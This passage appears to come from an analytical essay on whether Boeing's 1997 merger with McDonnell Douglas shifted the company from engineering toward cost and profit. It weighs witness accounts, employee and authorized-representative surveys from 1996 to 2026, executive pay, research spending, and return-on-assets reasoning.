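A manager can raise return on assets by earning more or by owning less. For example, a hypothetical company earns $10 million a year on assets of $100 million, a return of 10 percent. It sells a $40 million factory, pays the proceeds to shareholders and buys the parts from a supplier. Profit falls to $8 million because the parts now cost more, but the return rises to 8 ÷ 60, or about 13 percent, even though the company can no longer make the parts itself.

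Hart-Smith accepted RONA as a goal for a whole enterprise but objected to judging departments by it. He similarly objected to judging engineers by the cost of their drawings, since a better drawing could save far more in the factory. His argument is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about rewarding only what an employer can measure. It also supports the incentives reading, because in his account a measure can do the damage whatever managers believe about engineering. He wrote that the whole aircraft industry, not just McDonnell Douglas, had for years made each department minimize its own costs.

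Employees emailed the paper around Boeing and pinned it to factory noticeboards, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). A Deutsche Bank analyst called it "more of a rant than anything." Boeing officials would not discuss it directly but argued that suppliers offered the best technology from around the world and that competition from Airbus left Boeing no choice. Dan Becker, a vice president, wanted partners to share the risk on the next airliner because Boeing needed to spend less on development.

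That airliner became the 787. Catchpole (2020) recounts in *The forces behind Boeing's long descent* that it entered service three years late and $25 billion over budget after suppliers failed to deliver what Boeing had asked of them. Jim Albaugh, a later head of the airliner business, admitted that Hart-Smith's paper had been "pretty prescient," according to Gates in *Ex-Boeing engineer, sidelined after a 787 critique, defends troubled plane*. But Hart-Smith had predicted lost profits and skills, not crashes. The accuracy of his predictions supports the claim that Boeing's priorities had changed harmfully, but it does little to connect those priorities with a flight-control program that depended on a single sensor.

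### What Stonecipher said he intended

Investors admired Stonecipher when he retired as Boeing's second-in-command in 2002. The Seattle Times' *New bottom line is retirement* (2002) described him as Condit's "bad cop," who collected daily cash-flow reports and urged others to watch the figures. A fund analyst regretted his departure, saying that Boeing's brilliant engineers sometimes seemed not to care about shareholders. If he was right, that attitude was still common nearly five years after the merger.

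In 2004, after returning to Boeing as chief executive, Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune that when people said he had changed Boeing's culture, "that was the intent." He wanted it "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm." He added that Boeing was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money.

Stonecipher's remark was closer to a boast when he made it, though writers now tend to treat it as a confession. *Stonecipher's style helps Boeing* (Carpenter, 2004) reported that July that Boeing's shares had risen 30 percent in about a year, so he had good reason to take credit for a transformation. He may have overstated how much he had changed the company, but the remark is still good evidence of what he wanted, and it agrees with what he had been doing since 1997.

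Stonecipher's statement of his purpose is much weaker evidence of how any change came about than of what he intended. He could have persuaded people, or he could have changed what the company measured and whom it promoted, and described his purpose the same way in either case. He also said he was responding to what investors wanted, so market pressure could explain the change too. Leaders often intend changes that do not take hold, and a historian would need evidence about the engineers and managers below him to show that this one did.

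### Accounts written after the crashes

Bloomberg journalist Peter Robison first visited Boeing in 1998 and remembered a company in conflict with itself. In an excerpt from *Flying Blind* (2021), his book on the 737 MAX crashes, published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, he writes that the merger brought "hordes of cutthroat managers" from defense contracting into a more professorial company. A federal mediator in the 2000 strike privately described the merger as "hunter killer assassins" meeting Boy Scouts. In Robison's view, the managers from McDonnell Douglas prevailed.

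Robison interviewed Boeing engineers for hundreds of hours, according to *Lessons of Boeing's Cultural Decline* (Haupt, 2022), a report of a public conversation with him. The most useful details he gave there concern appraisals. According to one engineer's evaluation, the company measured ideas in dollars, and another engineer had specific targets tied to cutting costs. Appraisals are written at the time, so hindsight cannot have altered them, although Haupt gives no dates for these two. The mediator's remark is less reliable, because Robison said the mediator made it in a conversation with an engineer, which suggests that Robison learned of it second-hand. But Useem quoted an insider in 2000 who spoke of "the Boy Scouts vs. the mercenaries," so people at Boeing were already using such language then.

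Other journalists weigh the same events differently. The New Republic's 2019 *Crash Course* blames a managerial revolution that Stonecipher brought from General Electric by way of McDonnell Douglas. Catchpole also begins with the merger but reports a less direct connection to the 737 MAX. One of his sources, the consultant Scott Hamilton, argues that the 787's overruns forced Boeing to put new engines on the 737 in 2011 instead of designing a new aircraft. If so, the decisions Hart-Smith had criticized affected the 737 MAX through Boeing's finances, even if its engineers were as careful as their predecessors.

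Journalists had made the link with the merger before the crashes. In February 2011, six months before Boeing launched the 737 MAX, the Los Angeles Times column *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing* described a merged company that seemed to prize short-term profits over engineering expertise. The column was written with hindsight about the 787, but not about MCAS.

The later accounts also overlap in their sources. Sorscher appears in Fortune in 2000, The Seattle Times in 2003, KNKX's report in 2013 and The New Republic in 2019. Fortune (2024) used Useem's description of the old Boeing as an association of engineers to explain what the merger had changed. Useem's original article added that these engineers at times showed "an almost willful disregard for financial realities".

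### How far to trust the witnesses

Hindsight is the most serious problem with what people said after 2018. After two crashes, former employees are likely to remember warning signs whether or not the company had changed. Early complaints are stronger evidence because fewer people would have made them without good cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of former engineers would now describe a decline if one had happened, and 80 percent would do so if it had not. A reader who first thought a decline was as likely as not should, after hearing one of them describe it, raise that probability only to 95 ÷ (95 + 80), or about 54 percent. If the figures in 2000 were 60 and 20 percent, the same complaint would justify a probability of 60 ÷ (60 + 20), or 75 percent.

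They count for more still if they were specific enough to turn out wrong.

| Witness | What they feared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers writing to Condit, 2000 | Boeing would no longer take the big gamble on a new aircraft | Boeing began the 787 program in 2003 |
| Collins, 2000 | Mediocrity, if the McDonnell Douglas outlook spread | Too vague to judge |
| Hart-Smith, 2001 | Outsourcing would raise costs and drain profits and skills | The 787 ran years late and far over budget |
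| Sorscher, early 2000s | Lost market share and jobs; a grounded aircraft would cost more than outsourcing saved | Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 and the 737 MAX in 2019 |

Sorscher came nearest to predicting the disaster, but he told The New Republic that he had mostly worried about market share and employment and had not imagined anything like MCAS. The record makes the critics look somewhat more prescient than they were, because journalists looked for warnings that came true and nobody has collected the gloomy memos that proved mistaken. The engineers were also eager to build a rival to Airbus's double-decker, but Boeing's managers thought too few airlines would buy one. Airbus built its double-decker as the A380 and stopped production in 2021 for lack of orders.

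Journalists also hear more from people with a grievance, so their reporting may overstate how common discontent was. The strike is some evidence that it was widespread, since by Boeing's own count about 17,000 of the 22,000 people the union represented took part. But they had voted only narrowly to strike, and a person could strike over the bonus without holding any view about McDonnell Douglas. One striker who wrote about the strike for AVweb, an aviation news site, admitted that he could not claim to be neutral.

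Hart-Smith had more reason than most to resent Boeing, because managers told him to keep out of the 787 program after he criticized its design. But he sided with the company in a 2024 dispute over the plane's safety, which suggests that he did not simply want to hurt it. A Boeing engineer named Sam Salehpour had told the US Senate that small gaps in the 787's fuselage joints could lead to a catastrophe, and the Seattle Times asked Hart-Smith to check the data. He calculated that closing a gap would begin to damage the material at about 0.11 inches, while the largest gap in Boeing's sample of 28 aircraft was 0.035 inches. Gates reports that Hart-Smith concluded Salehpour was mistaken and considered the gaps a financial disaster but not a safety issue. Salehpour stood by his position.

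SPEEA's leaders had an institutional reason to dislike the merger. McDonnell Douglas's engineers were not unionized, so the share of Boeing's engineers and technicians whom the union represented fell from about 85 to 43 percent after it. Blaming the newcomers also helped hold together members who had never thought of themselves as militant.

People may remember the years before 1997 as better than they were. Strains between Boeing and its engineers had led to a one-day strike in January 1993, according to Rieder's *SPEEA Union (Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace)* (2000). T. Wilson, a chairman the engineers revered, had barely kept Boeing out of bankruptcy after it launched the 747, but in 1998 he told Condit that Condit had the tougher job.

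The best evidence that Boeing's priorities changed after 1997 is that both sides agreed they had. Bofferding and Sorscher deplored the change, while Belyamani, Dagnon and Stonecipher welcomed it, and all five described it before the crashes. The managers had no grievance against Boeing and no reason to flatter the union. This agreement solidly supports the first part of the popular claim, that priorities changed, at least on cost and profit, but none of the five said that Boeing had begun to accept more danger.

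Accounts differ on what McDonnell Douglas brought to Boeing. Robison describes ruthless managers with the win-at-all-costs habits of defense contracting. Useem thought McDonnell Douglas had been known for caution. Paul Almeida, who led the federation that SPEEA had joined, told Braham that government contracts had let it build in a profit margin more easily than a seller of airliners could. These descriptions could all be true, but they don't show that a single outlook spread from McDonnell Douglas to Boeing.

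The witnesses are more specific about how the change happened. They mention weekly spreadsheets, appraisals in dollars, supervisors' control of raises, and the dismissal of Woodard and several other Boeing veterans in 1998. These are easier to remember than a gradual change of belief, so the witnesses may give them too much weight. Sorscher's uncle, the accounting professor Sidney Davidson, attributed the change to the industry rather than to villains or new beliefs. He told Sorscher that aircraft manufacturing had matured, and that any company in it would come to focus less on engineering and more on managing suppliers. Sorscher thought Davidson was wrong about aircraft but found the argument hard to dismiss.

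## What surveys of Boeing employees measured from 1996 to 2026

Surveys reach employees who would never contact a journalist, and all respondents answer the same questions. Most surveys of Boeing's workforce since the merger have measured morale. The surveys of authorized representatives, which began in 2016, relate more closely to safety.

### Two decades of questionnaires

In 1996 the political scientist Edward Greenberg and three colleagues began a study of Boeing's airliner business. It covered 3,500 employees, from senior managers to assembly-line workers, according to Cascade PBS (2009). The team published its results in 2010 in the book *Turbulence*. Two team members, the sociologist Leon Grunberg and the psychologist Sarah Moore, later wrote a sequel, *Emerging From Turbulence*. By then the study had run for two decades, according to KNKX's *New Book Explores Changing Attitudes Among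 Boeing Workers About The Company* (2015).

The study has no baseline from before the companies announced the merger in December 1996. *Surviving repeated waves of organizational downsizing* (2006), one of the project's journal papers, reports that employees filled in questionnaires in 1997, 1999 and 2003, and the book also draws on a 2006 survey. Employees already knew about the merger when they answered in 1997, and some may have answered after it took effect that August.

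Grunberg, Moore and colleagues (2008), in *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects*, followed 525 workers who answered four questionnaires over ten years. The paper's title mentions only "a Large Company," but the authors, years and events match the Boeing study. The workers went through a difficult financial period, several large rounds of layoffs, new technology and a reduction in layers of management. By the fourth questionnaire, shortly after the company's finances had recovered strongly, most of their attitudes toward their jobs and employer had returned to their initial levels. Many of the measures of health and of the relation between work and family showed lasting effects, some good and some bad.

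This recovery weakens the case for citing the study as proof that the merger permanently damaged morale. In *Rough Landings*, an article adapted from the book, Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues (2010) date the rebound from the launch of the 787 program in 2003. Stonecipher, whom many employees blamed for changing Boeing, returned as chief executive that December, so part of the rebound happened under him. One engineer told the researchers that the 787 was the most important change in ten years because it showed that Boeing was willing to invest. Morale seems to have followed the company's prospects more closely than its management philosophy.

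The 525 workers had also stayed at Boeing for ten years, while others retired, quit, lost their jobs or stopped answering. If all 3,500 employees were in the study at the start, this analysis covers only 15 percent of them. The researchers compared the same people over time, so the recovery can't be the result of unhappy employees dropping out of the average. But the recovery applies only to those who stayed, and people who left because they were unhappy might have given very different answers in 2006.

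### Separating the merger from the layoffs

Greenberg and colleagues blame the earlier fall in satisfaction on the merger, repeated layoffs, cultural changes and a focus on short-term profits, but do not say how much each contributed. The publisher's description of Greenberg's *Turbulence* also mentions outsourcing, rapid technological change and lean production, a way of running factories with little inventory or wasted effort. Boeing made many of these changes within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

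The team could study layoffs best, because layoffs affected some workers much more than others. *Differences in Psychological and Physical Health Among Layoff Survivors* (Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg, 2001) compared 2,279 workers. Those who had any personal contact with layoffs, even through a friend or coworker, felt less secure in their jobs and reported more depression and poorer health. Workers the company had laid off and then rehired also had more injuries at work. *Repeated Downsizing Contact* (Moore, Grunberg and Greenberg, 2004) compared 1,244 workers who had had contact with layoffs never, once or twice. Workers with more contact were less sure of what their jobs required and more likely to intend to quit, and repeated contact did not make them more resilient.

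These comparisons don't fully prove that layoffs were the cause, since Boeing may have cut jobs first in units that were already struggling. They are still stronger evidence than the study can offer about the merger, which affected all Boeing employees at once and so left no comparison group. Engineers who fear losing their jobs have a reason to keep bad news quiet whatever their managers believe about engineering, so layoffs could have made people less candid even if McDonnell Douglas's outlook never spread to Boeing. However, the papers on layoffs measured employees' well-being, not whether they spoke up.

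Greenberg and colleagues rely more on what employees told them when they discuss speaking up. They describe a "culture of fear, distrust and silence" that emerged at about the time of the merger. They say this culture silenced employees who warned early in the 787 program that Boeing was outsourcing too much of the work. Boeing conceded part of this in 2010, when it told The Seattle Times that it was hiring consultants to end a climate in which employees were sometimes reluctant to speak up or ask for help. The recovery in morale does not refute the claim, because satisfied employees can still be reluctant to speak up.

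The evidence that the silence began with the merger is weaker. *Rough Landings* supports it mainly with recollections, such as a manager's comment in the 2006 survey that Boeing had lost its "moral compass" since Stonecipher took over. Greenberg and colleagues also say the new management came largely from McDonnell Douglas, which overstates that company's share of the top posts. They accept that the old Boeing had become bloated and slow and had to change quickly to compete.

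The book's subtitle, *Boeing and the State of American Workers and Managers*, presents Boeing as an example of conditions in American workplaces more broadly. Northwest Labor Press (2011) pointed this out when it interviewed Grunberg and Moore. If many American companies went through similar changes without acquiring McDonnell Douglas, the acquisition is less likely to have caused the changes at Boeing.

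Boeing's own figures suggest that morale fell quickly before it recovered. The share of employees who rated the company well as a place to work dropped from 61 percent in 1998 to 39 percent in 2000. The drop came soon after the merger, but also during the years of the job cuts, Airbus's gains and the engineers' strike. A figure from 1995 or 1996 would help show whether the decline began earlier.

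### Undue pressure in 2016

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about undue pressure, and 523 people had responded by November 28. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. Boeing's slides are in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of an October 2019 hearing.

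Critics most often quote the result that 39 percent answered yes to the statement "I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure." In its final report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported this as 39 percent who believed they had experienced undue pressure. That is a stronger claim, because someone can notice a situation that might lead to undue pressure without experiencing any. In the same survey, 24 percent agreed with a statement that used the words "I have experienced undue pressure," but it covered only pressure from outside the person's direct reporting line.

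Of the 39 percent who had met such situations, 20 percent said it had happened once, 65 percent a few times and 11 percent several times. The other 4 percent, about eight people, said it happened frequently.

Boeing defined undue pressure broadly, to include threatening representatives, looking for one who would agree with management, and failing to give them enough time to do the work. High workload and tight schedules were among the main themes in the comments, so the 39 percent may include people who were only rushed as well as people whom a manager had bullied. This breadth is not a serious flaw in a test of the incentives reading, because schedule targets would be expected to reduce care partly by leaving people too little time.

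Ninety percent of respondents were comfortable reporting pressure to their own management, and 82 percent trusted the process to deal with it, but 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 percent were comfortable going to their managers but also worried about the consequences. The comments suggest this was because direct managers tended to understand the problem, while the pressure often came from more senior ones. When a member of Congress asked Muilenburg about the 39 percent at the hearing, he stressed instead that 97 percent understood how to report undue pressure.

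The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out that Boeing ran the survey at the height of the 737 MAX's certification. Boeing's summary of the comments lists the 787 and its aviation services business as the areas of concern but does not mention the 737 MAX. The slides give only the main themes, so some representatives on the 737 MAX may well have complained too. Still, the survey is better evidence of a problem across Boeing's airliner business than of one in the 737 MAX program, which produced MCAS.

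Boeing's slides, which date from nearly two years before the first crash, attributed much of the trouble to how the company had organized the work. Development programs asked senior engineers to find cheaper ways to show that a design met the rules, and some of these engineers then had to approve the result on the FAA's behalf. The slides advised managers to give the search for cheaper methods to someone else and to consider a reporting line independent of the program.

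The FAA interviewed about 50 authorized representatives on the same subject between August 2016 and January 2017 and, according to Boeing's slides, found no case of undue pressure that had gone unaddressed. This does not necessarily contradict the survey. Representatives wrote in their survey comments that they handled such situations themselves without escalating them, which would leave no open case for the FAA to find. Some may also have been less frank in an FAA interview than on a questionnaire.

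### The surveys of 2019, 2021 and 2022

Boeing surveyed its representatives again in 2019, and in 2022 it paid an outside firm, Integrity Lab, to survey them. Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who studies corporate compliance, founded the firm. The FAA held its own interviews between the two surveys. The table quotes the original wording where it is available. The 2019 and 2022 figures come from Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* (2022) and Gates's *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*.

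| Date | Who asked | Who answered | Statement or subject | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Boeing | 523 | "I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure" | 39% |
| November 2016 | Boeing | 523 | "I am concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure" | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | About 600 | Met interference or undue pressure | 40.1% or 44% |
| 2019 | Boeing | About 600 | Concerned about retaliation | 37.1% |
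| May–July 2021 | FAA | 32 | Cited experiences "that indicate the environment does not support (their) independence" | 35% |
| May 2022 | Integrity Lab | About 710 | Met or perceived interference | 13.9% |
| May 2022 | Integrity Lab | About 710 | "some concern around retaliation for reporting an interference issue" | 24.1% |

Aviation Week says 40.1 percent of representatives reported pressure in 2019, while Gates says 44 percent, and neither explains the difference. Their figures for representatives who feared retaliation both round to 37 percent.

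Journalists have sometimes made the results sound worse than they were. A caption in Aviation Week says that nearly 25 percent of Boeing employees believe pointing out safety issues will lead to retaliation. The 24.1 percent were authorized representatives, not employees in general, and they had expressed "some concern" about retaliation for reporting interference. Having some concern about retaliation is milder than believing it will happen, and someone could worry about accusing a manager of interference but still feel free to report a faulty part.

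Soltes said that in similar surveys at large multinational companies, about 20 percent of employees typically fear retaliation, so the Boeing representatives surveyed in 2022 were only a little more fearful than employees elsewhere. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, told Gates that a quarter was "a terrible result" and that no one should fear retaliation. His view is persuasive because these employees' specific job was to tell Boeing when a design did not comply. But fear that is nearly as common at other large companies is poor evidence for the popular view that Boeing's culture is unusual.

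Reported interference dropped sharply between 2019 and 2022, but the two surveys differed in their questions and respondents. Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself, while Integrity Lab wrote new questions for the 2022 survey with help from the FAA. Experienced engineers left during the pandemic, and the FAA complained in 2021 that Boeing was replacing them with younger people who lacked the necessary expertise. Soltes said that those who reported interference in 2022 most often gave examples from the past. Newcomers had fewer past experiences to report, so the rate could have fallen somewhat even if managers' behavior hadn't changed.

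The survey also asked the representatives whether interference had changed. About 49 percent thought it was becoming less of a problem, 6 percent thought it was getting worse, and the rest saw no change. Asking directly avoids having to compare two questionnaires, but people who know that their company is trying to reform may be inclined to say that the reform is working.

### Sampling error and missing answers

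If the people who answer are a random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error for a percentage is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people who replied. For the 2016 survey p is 0.39 and n is 523, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61 / 523), or about 4 percentage points either way. If Boeing had about 1,000 representatives then, as it did in 2019, the margin shrinks to about 3 points, because more than half of them had answered.

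The FAA's 2021 result is far less precise. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the agency had interviewed 32 people, so its 35 percent amounts to about 11 of them. The same formula gives a margin of error of more than 16 points, so the true share could have been anywhere from about 19 to 51 percent. An FAA official nonetheless wrote to Boeing that August that its culture appeared to hamper the representatives, according to Levin in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. The agency opened a review and planned an anonymous survey of all 1,400 people in the unit.

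Between 2019 and 2022, reported interference fell by at least 26 points and fear of retaliation by 13, more than chance can explain. The two surveys had about 600 and 710 respondents, so the margin of error for the difference between them is about 5 points.

The formula ignores people who did not reply, however, and they may differ from those who did. Sixty percent of the representatives replied in 2019 and 71 percent in 2022, which Soltes considered high for such surveys. Based on Aviation Week's figures, the share of all representatives who had encountered interference in 2019 could have ranged from 24 percent, if none of those who did not reply had encountered any, to 64 percent, if all of them had. For 2022, the range is 10 to 39 percent.

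These ranges overlap, so the true rate may not have changed. But for it to have been, for example, 30 percent in both years, about 15 percent of those who did not answer in 2019 would have to have faced interference, compared with about 69 percent in 2022. Such a large change seems hard to explain. The new wording and new members are more plausible reasons to doubt the improvement than the missing answers.

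Respondents also criticized the 2016 questionnaire for having no neutral answer, so people who were unsure had to choose a side. Boeing's later surveys may have handled this differently, and even a small change in the available answers can move a percentage by several points.

The earliest of these surveys of representatives came nineteen years after the merger, so we don't know whether the 39 percent who perceived pressure in 2016 was higher or lower than the share before the merger. Representatives also worked under a different arrangement in 1996, before the ODA program. The surveys are good evidence that many representatives perceived pressure while Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX, but not that the merger contributed to it.

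### Pride in the company

In February 2025, six months after Kelly Ortberg became chief executive, Boeing surveyed its whole workforce. Catchpole reported for Reuters that 82 percent of employees took part and that Ortberg expected the results to be "brutal to leadership." Sixty-seven percent of respondents said they were proud to work at Boeing, compared with 91 percent in 2013, according to FLYING's *Boeing Attempts to Shift Culture After Employee Survey Shows Morale Issues* (2025). The 2025 figure would have been 73 percent even if every employee who did not respond had been proud.

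Airways reported that a majority of employees thought their direct managers were effective, while only 42 percent had confidence in senior leaders. The comments of 2016 also showed more trust in direct managers than in senior leaders, although that survey covered a few hundred specialists and this one covered the whole company. FlightGlobal reported that employees also said it was hard to raise concerns without fear of retaliation and that leaders did not hold poor performers accountable.

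Only 27 percent of employees would highly recommend Boeing as a place to work, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing sets new values after 'brutal' employee feedback*. This does not show that morale had reached a new low, because highly recommending an employer is a tougher test than rating it well, as 61 percent did in 1998 and 39 percent did in 2000.

Boeing had published more favorable survey results three years earlier. In 2021 it introduced a set of habits called "Seek, Speak & Listen," meant to get employees to share their views. Boeing (2022) announced that 85 percent of those surveyed used the habits every day and that 74 percent thought the habits helped teams deal with problems before they became serious. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and a year later employees said they found it difficult to raise concerns. Employees may find a program useful and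 still be afraid to report a problem, so asking whether the program helps does not measure that fear.

By November 2025, 79 percent of respondents said they were proud to work at Boeing, up 12 points in nine months, according to the company's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026). Boeing did not say how many people responded. In April 2026, in *Culture change continues to gain momentum* (2026), it still cited the figure as its latest and as proof that its culture was measurably improving.

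Boeing's own figures suggest that pride is a poor measure of the kind of culture that matters for safety. In 2013, sixteen years after the merger, 91 percent of employees surveyed reported pride in the company, which was then developing the 737 MAX. The share was lower in 2025, after two crashes and the loss of the panel had damaged Boeing's reputation. Employees' pride probably reflects how well Boeing is doing, as their morale did when the company was receiving many orders for the 787. A lasting fall in the share who are afraid to report a problem would be a better sign of reform. Boeing said the answers to every repeated question had improved by November 2025, but in its announcement it gave a percentage only for pride.

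## What company records show about pay, spending and control before 2019

Unlike the surveys, Boeing's filings start before the merger, so readers can use them to compare the company before and after it. They are also more reliable than memories on dates and amounts, because a company can face penalties for filing false statements. But they contain little about what people believed or how anyone below the top managers worked.

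### Who gained control in 1997

Shareholders received Boeing and McDonnell Douglas's *Joint Proxy Statement/Prospectus* before voting on the merger in July 1997. Under its terms, McDonnell Douglas's directors would choose one-third of the new board from among themselves, subject to Boeing's approval. They chose Stonecipher, the former chairman John McDonnell, the consultant Kenneth Duberstein, and John Biggs, who ran the pension investor TIAA-CREF. Frank Shrontz, Condit's predecessor as chief executive, left the board the day they joined, according to Boeing's announcement.

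Each McDonnell Douglas share became 1.3 Boeing shares, which gave McDonnell Douglas's shareholders about 28 percent of the merged company. McDonnell Douglas's directors and executives had owned 12.7 percent of their company, so they would hold about 3.5 percent of the merged one. Boeing's directors and executives had owned 1.3 percent of Boeing and would hold about 0.9 percent. The joke that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money had some basis, because the largest personal stakes came from the smaller company. But 3.5 percent is far too little to outvote other shareholders, and many of the people who held it never worked for Boeing.

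The top managers were a more mixed group than the popular account suggests. Boeing's first proxy statement after the merger, sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, lists its chief executive and four other highly paid executives. Airliner head Ron Woodard, finance chief Boyd Givan and Condit had each been at Boeing for more than 31 years. Only Stonecipher came from McDonnell Douglas. John McLuckey came from Rockwell, whose aerospace and defense businesses Boeing had bought in December 1996, eight months before the merger. If defense managers did bring a new outlook to Boeing, some of them could have brought it from Rockwell.

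The balance shifted over the next two years. Boeing dismissed Woodard, and Debby Hopkins, who came from General Motors, replaced Givan. McDonnell Douglas's influence on the board lasted longer. Duberstein and McDonnell were still directors in 2011, when Boeing launched the 737 MAX.

By 2019, engineers on each aircraft program reported mainly to its business managers and only secondarily to the chief engineer. Boeing's proxy statements do not list engineers' managers, and its filings do not show when this arrangement began. This is a serious gap because Andrew Hopkins's explanation of the crashes depends on the arrangement. If engineers already reported to program managers when they designed the 777 in the early 1990s, the merger did not create the structure he criticizes.

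### What Boeing measured and paid for

In July 1998, Boeing (1998) announced financial goals, and Condit called long-term shareholder value "the principal measure of our success." Boeing wanted its total shareholder return, meaning dividends plus the rise in the share price, to be in the top quarter of leading manufacturers. It also aimed for a net profit of 7 percent of sales and for inventory to turn over more than four times a year instead of about twice.

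The 7 percent profit target was well above what Boeing had been earning. From 1992 to 1996 its profits were between 1.8 and 4.9 percent of sales, according to the merger prospectus. McDonnell Douglas had not reached 7 percent in those years either, and its best result was 5.7 percent. Stonecipher may have argued for a more ambitious target, but Boeing wasn't simply adopting McDonnell Douglas's standard. Boeing also had an immediate reason to promise improvement, since it expected to earn less than 2 percent in 1998 after the production breakdown of autumn 1997.

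In January 2000, Boeing extended the new measures to most non-union employees through an annual bonus (Boeing, 2000). The bonus depended on economic profit (operating profit after taxes, less a charge for capital), which Debby Hopkins had explained to managers the year before. Employees would receive an extra week's pay if the company met its target and up to two weeks' if it exceeded it. More than 80,000 people were eligible. The plan did not cover the engineers who went on strike around Seattle a month later, because they belonged to a bargaining unit, but it could cover their managers.

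The bonus was probably too small to change how anyone designed an aircraft. A week's pay is about 2 percent of a year's salary, and no single employee could noticeably affect the economic profit of a company with nearly 200,000 people. The bonus may have mainly served to show employees what their leaders cared about, which is the effect Schein's theory emphasizes.

Top executives had much stronger incentives. The 1998 proxy statement listed four goals for their pay: aligning it with shareholder interests, recruiting and keeping good executives, linking pay to performance, and balancing short-term and long-term incentives. Safety was not on the list, though it could count as performance.

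At the end of 1997, Stonecipher held options to buy 1.17 million Boeing shares at fixed prices. They were worth about $40.6 million, compared with $10.5 million for Condit's. Each one-dollar rise in Boeing's share price would have added $1.17 million to the value of Stonecipher's options, more than his yearly salary of $900,000. These options were the clearest incentive that came from McDonnell Douglas, which had granted them before the merger converted them into options on Boeing shares.

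Boeing already used share-based pay before it merged with McDonnell Douglas. Dollars & Sense, an economics magazine, dates executives' stock options at Boeing to 1998, but Boeing granted options to Condit, Givan and Woodard in February 1997, six months before the merger. It had granted options to more than 13,000 people the year before. Boeing also had the ShareValue Trust, a fund through which employees shared in gains on the company's stock. In December 1997, Boeing (1997) put another $550 million into the trust so that former McDonnell Douglas employees could take part. In this case the incentive spread from Boeing to McDonnell Douglas, the opposite of what the culture-transfer reading predicts.

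By the time of the crashes, executives could earn far more. Dollars & Sense puts McNerney's total earnings at $239 million by his retirement and Muilenburg's at $72 million for 2018 and 2019.

Some shareholders worried that Boeing's share buybacks were distorting executives' pay, and the company's *2019 Proxy Statement* (2019) put a shareholder proposal on this question to a vote. Boeing's annual bonus formula then included earnings per share, which a company can raise by buying back shares even if its profit stays the same. For example, a company with a profit of $10 billion and 600 million shares earns $16.67 per share. If it buys back 60 million shares and its profit doesn't change, it earns $18.52 per share, or 11 percent more. An executive who could raise earnings per share through buybacks would have less need to raise it by building better aircraft.

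### Research spending as a share of sales

Before the merger, Boeing spent a much larger share of its sales on research and development than McDonnell Douglas did. The percentages below come from the sales and research figures in the merger prospectus.

| Year | Boeing | McDonnell Douglas | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 6.1% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 1993 | 6.5% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| 1994 | 7.8% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
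| 1995 | 6.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| 1996 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 4.3% |

Part of the gap reflects the companies' different businesses, so it is weaker evidence of different attitudes to engineering than it first appears. In 1996, airliners brought in about 75 percent of Boeing's revenue and 24 percent of McDonnell Douglas's. An airliner manufacturer pays for its own development, while the government pays for much of the development of a fighter or missile under contract. That contract work may not appear as the company's research expense.

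Boeing's research spending also fell before the merger, from $1.7 billion in 1994 to $1.2 billion in 1996, as the company finished the 777 and had no other large airliner to develop. Even without any cuts after 1997, adding McDonnell Douglas's accounts to Boeing's would have lowered the ratio from 5.3 to 4.3 percent. Comparing the old Boeing with the merged company without adjusting for this overstates the decline in research.

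Boeing cut research spending after the merger. Its annual reports show that it spent about $1.3 billion on research in 1999, or 2.3 percent of sales, which was less in dollars than Boeing and McDonnell Douglas together had spent in 1996. The share rose to more than 9 percent in 2009, partly because Boeing moved the cost of several 787 test aircraft into its research accounts. In 2018 it was about 3.2 percent.

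Because of these swings, either side can find a pair of years that supports it. The figures suggest a collapse between 1994 and 1999 but a revival between 1996 and 2009. Comparing 1996 with 2018 is fairer because neither year was the peak of a large program. Between those years, research spending fell by about a quarter as a share of sales. After inflation, the merged company spent more on research in 2018 than the two companies had in 1996, but its sales had grown faster.

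### The 787 and return on net assets

Boeing changed its use of capital most visibly on the 787. On earlier airliners, it had bought many parts from suppliers but designed most of the aircraft itself. On the 787, it asked its main partners to design whole sections and pay for much of the development and tooling, which reduced Boeing's initial investment. Boeing would repay them through the price of each section once deliveries to customers began.

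Critics often attribute the 787 contracts to return on net assets (RONA), a measure that divides profit by the assets a company uses. Hart-Smith's 2001 paper attacking RONA is good evidence that engineers saw it being used inside the company. But the goals Boeing announced between 1998 and 2000 were for shareholder return, net profit, inventory turnover and economic profit. The claim that RONA in particular drove the 787 contracts rests on critics' reports.

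It may not matter much whether Boeing used RONA or economic profit. In the earlier example, selling a $40 million factory cut a company's assets from $100 million to $60 million and its profit from $10 million to $8 million, which raised its RONA from 10 to about 13 percent. The sale's effect on economic profit depends on how much the company charges itself for capital.

| Annual charge for capital | Economic profit before the sale | Economic profit after the sale |
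|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 − 4 = $6 million | 8 − 2.4 = $5.6 million |
| 5% | 10 − 5 = $5 million | 8 − 3 = $5 million |
| 10% | 10 − 10 = $0 | 8 − 6 = $2 million |

The company gives up $2 million in profit to free $40 million in capital, so the sale raises economic profit whenever the capital charge is above 5 percent. Large manufacturers generally assume a higher cost of capital than that, so a manager judged on economic profit would usually have made the same choice as one judged on RONA.

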